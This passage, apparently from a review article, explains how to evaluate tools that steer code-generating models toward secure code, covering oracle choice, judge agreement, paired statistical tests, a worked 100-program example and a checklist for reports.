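COBALT found 90 such provable flaws in 250 programs written by five models. Six other tools, including Semgrep, Bandit and CodeQL, together flagged only 2 of the 90, and CodeQL flagged none. In both cases, Semgrep flagged a call to `strcat` elsewhere in the code, not the overflow that Z3 had proved.

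The study shows that common analysers can miss a whole class of arithmetic errors. It doesn't measure their overall recall, because COBALT selected the flaws and nobody counted the ones it missed. Blain and Noiseux also founded the company that makes COBALT. Their proofs allow n to have any value, although a caller may limit it. On an ordinary 64-bit system, C also calculates this size with 64-bit numbers, so no positive 32-bit n could make it wrap around. Blain and Noiseux did reproduce six of seven selected findings by running code, which supports those six but not the others.

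### Choosing an oracle

The oracle decides which programs count as secure, so its mistakes affect every result. The main options suit different kinds of code:

| Oracle | What it requires | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|
| Security tests | A test for each task, written by someone who knows the weakness | Single functions with a known risk |
| Live exploits | A running application and attack scripts | Servers and other complete applications |
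| Model judge | A precise question and some human labels to check it | Tasks without security tests |
| Human review | Trained reviewers and a written definition of "secure" | Checking a sample of the other oracles' verdicts |

A good security test checks what the program does, not which function it calls. To test password storage, for example, Rahman and colleagues hash the same password twice and require different results. Any correct use of a salt passes, whichever library the model used. Tests can still miss attacks their writers didn't consider, and they sometimes reject safe code. Han and colleagues found a program that blocked a malicious request by raising an exception, but the benchmark's test counted this as a failure.

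Reference programs can reveal errors in the tests. Santos de Moura and colleagues explain that every CWEval task comes with two reference programs, an insecure one that passes only the functional test and a secure one that also passes the security test. If the insecure program passes the security test, or the secure one fails it, the test is wrong.

A live exploit that succeeds is the most convincing evidence that code is insecure, but one that fails is much weaker evidence that code is secure. With DeepSeek on BaxBench, Steering reduced the share of applications that the exploits could break from 32.1% to 22.2%. The share of working applications also fell, from 65.9% to 48.0%, mostly because the model had removed the network address that both the tests and the exploits needed. Among working applications, the insecure share was 41.0% without Steering and 40.4% with it, so almost all of the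 apparent gain came from applications that no longer worked.

A model judge needs no tests, but it's hard to tell how far to trust it. Lunghi and colleagues used GPT-5.1 as the judge for RiskyPy and asked two software engineering experts to label 50 of the programs independently. The experts agreed on only 33 (66%). One considered 30 programs secure and the other 17, so the measured security rate would be 60% or 34% depending on whose labels were used. The judge agreed with one expert on 74% of the programs and with the other on 72%, more often than the experts agreed with each other. Its verdicts are no worse than an expert's, but because experts disagree about which programs are secure, it's safer to use such a judge to compare two methods than to estimate how many programs are secure.

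The reviewers in Firouzi and Ghafari's study agreed far more often than the two experts did, with a Cohen's κ of 0.94 compared with 0.36, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The narrower question probably helped, because it's easier to decide whether a program contains one named weakness than whether anyone could exploit it at all. The reviewers also discussed their disagreements, and the paper doesn't make clear whether the 0.94 was calculated before or after those discussions.

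Strong models can miss many insecure programs when they don't know which weakness to look for. Rahman and colleagues checked detectors against security test results, at a setting where each detector wrongly flagged 12% of the secure programs. The static analysers detected 18% of the insecure programs, GPT-5.6 Sol detected 21%, and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that answered only yes or no detected 27%. These rates are low partly because some of the tests enforce requirements that are missing from the task description and can't be inferred from the code.

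Using several oracles helps to expose mistakes. *Position* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a program that loads data from a request header with `cPickle.loads`, which lets an attacker run code. CodeQL found nothing, apparently because it failed to track the data in a `try` block, but Bandit and GPT-4o both flagged the program. When two oracles disagree, a person should examine the program, because averaging the verdicts would hide the problem.

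### Comparing results on the same tasks

Because the task matters much more than the model, a fair test runs the model on the same tasks with and without the checker. Tessa and colleagues argue that published security rates often can't be compared, because each method is tested on its own tasks with its own analysers. For example, a rate of 80% for SVEN isn't equivalent to a rate of 80% for PromSec.

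Repeating a task adds less evidence than it seems to. Rahman and colleagues found that for 86% of insecure working programs, all the other working samples from the same model, task and temperature were insecure too. A hundred programs for ten tasks are therefore closer to ten independent observations than to a hundred. Adding tasks usually improves reliability more than adding runs does. A few runs per task are still necessary with hosted models, which can return different code even at temperature 0.

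McNemar's test suits this design because it uses only the tasks whose outcome changed. Suppose the checker turns 20 failures into secure, working programs and spoils 8 that were fine before. If the checker made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3.6% of the time, so the improvement is probably real. With 15 repaired and 8 spoiled, the figure would be 21%, which is too high to draw a conclusion.

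### An example with 100 programs

Recall, false alarms and repairs can be combined to estimate what a checker would do. Let N be the number of working programs without the checker, and let b be the share that are insecure. Let R be the analyser's recall and F its false-alarm rate, meaning the share of secure programs it flags. The repair rate r is the share of correctly flagged programs that become secure and still work. The breakage rate k is the share of flagged programs that stop working. The expected change in the number of secure, working programs is

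N × [b × R × r − (1 − b) × F × k]

The first part counts successful repairs, and the second counts good programs that the checker breaks.

For an open-weight model, b could be 40%, since Rahman and colleagues measured 24% to 60% for such models. Their static analysers had a recall of 15% and a false-alarm rate of 12%. For the other two values, this example assumes a repair rate of 80% and a breakage rate of 10%. The first is close to what SecReason achieved for Qwen with fitted rules, and the second is near the worst increase in failures that Han and colleagues measured after false alarms. For 100 working programs, the calculation goes as follows:

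1. 40 programs are insecure, and the analyser flags 6 of them.
2. The model repairs 4.8 of these, breaks 0.6 and leaves 0.6 insecure.
3. 60 programs are secure, and the analyser wrongly flags 7.2 of them.
4. The model breaks 0.7 of these and leaves the others secure.

The calculation also works for a frontier model. Rahman and colleagues found that 6% of Claude Opus 5's working programs and 8% of GPT-5.6 Sol's were insecure on a smaller set of 80 tasks, so b is 7%, the average of the two. The other values stay the same, although a frontier model's mistakes may well be harder for analysers to detect.

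| Outcome | Open-weight model, no checker | With checker | Frontier model, no checker | With checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure and working | 60 | 64.1 | 93 | 92.7 |
| Insecure and working | 40 | 34.6 | 7 | 6.1 |
| Not working | 0 | 1.3 | 0 | 1.2 |

The checker increases the number of good programs by about four for the open-weight model but slightly reduces it for the frontier model. The frontier model already writes so many secure programs that the few the checker breaks outnumber the ones it repairs. Some teams may still want the checker, because functional tests usually catch broken programs but not insecure ones.

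The formula also gives the most breakage a team can accept. For the open-weight model, the checker does more good than harm until the model breaks 67% of the secure programs that the analyser wrongly flags. For the frontier model, the limit is 7.5%. On BaxBench, breakage from the rule against listening on 0.0.0.0 would exceed both limits, because the models almost always removed the required address.

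Better rules would help the open-weight model most by raising recall. With 60% recall and the same false-alarm rate, the checker would add 18.5 good programs instead of 4.1. For the frontier model, lowering the false-alarm rate from 12% to 2% would turn the small loss into a small gain.

The estimated number of repairs depends heavily on whether recall was measured on new tasks. Han and colleagues measured 97.0% recall on the tasks used to write the rules and 7.0% on the other tasks. The open-weight model would repair 31 of its 40 insecure programs at the first rate and about two at the second.

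### What a report should contain

Anyone who publishes results for such a checker, or assesses one before buying it, should look for these measurements:

- **All three outcomes.** The number of programs that don't work, work but are insecure, or work and are secure, with and without the checker. Empty and unparseable programs belong in the first group.
- **The oracle and its errors.** How the researchers decided that a program was secure, whether this was independent of the guiding analyser, and how often the oracle agreed with people or reference programs.
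- **Recall and false-alarm rate.** Both measured on working programs that the model wrote without the checker, and listed by CWE, because a good average can conceal a class that the analyser never detects.
- **Results on new tasks.** Tasks that played no part in writing the rules, the suggested repairs or the prompts.
- **What happened after each alert.** Whether the model repaired the fault, kept it, broke the program, or removed the finding but left the program insecure. On RiskyPy, 8.6% to 12.1% of the cases under Steering ended in the last of these ways, though some of those programs may have contained an unrelated fault.
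- **How early findings turned out.** The share of findings that the checker made before the function was finished, and how many of those the model would have fixed without a warning.
- **Simple alternatives.** The same model with a security prompt, and the same rules applied after generation.
- **Uncertainty.** The number of tasks and runs, and a statistical test that compares results on the same tasks.
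- **Sensitivity to wording.** Results for rephrased requests. SafeCoder's security rate on one task fell from 89.0% to 86.3% when Tessa and colleagues reworded the prompt, which is a small change, but they tried only one rewording.
- **Cost.** Output tokens, including deleted code, and the total time the user has to wait.
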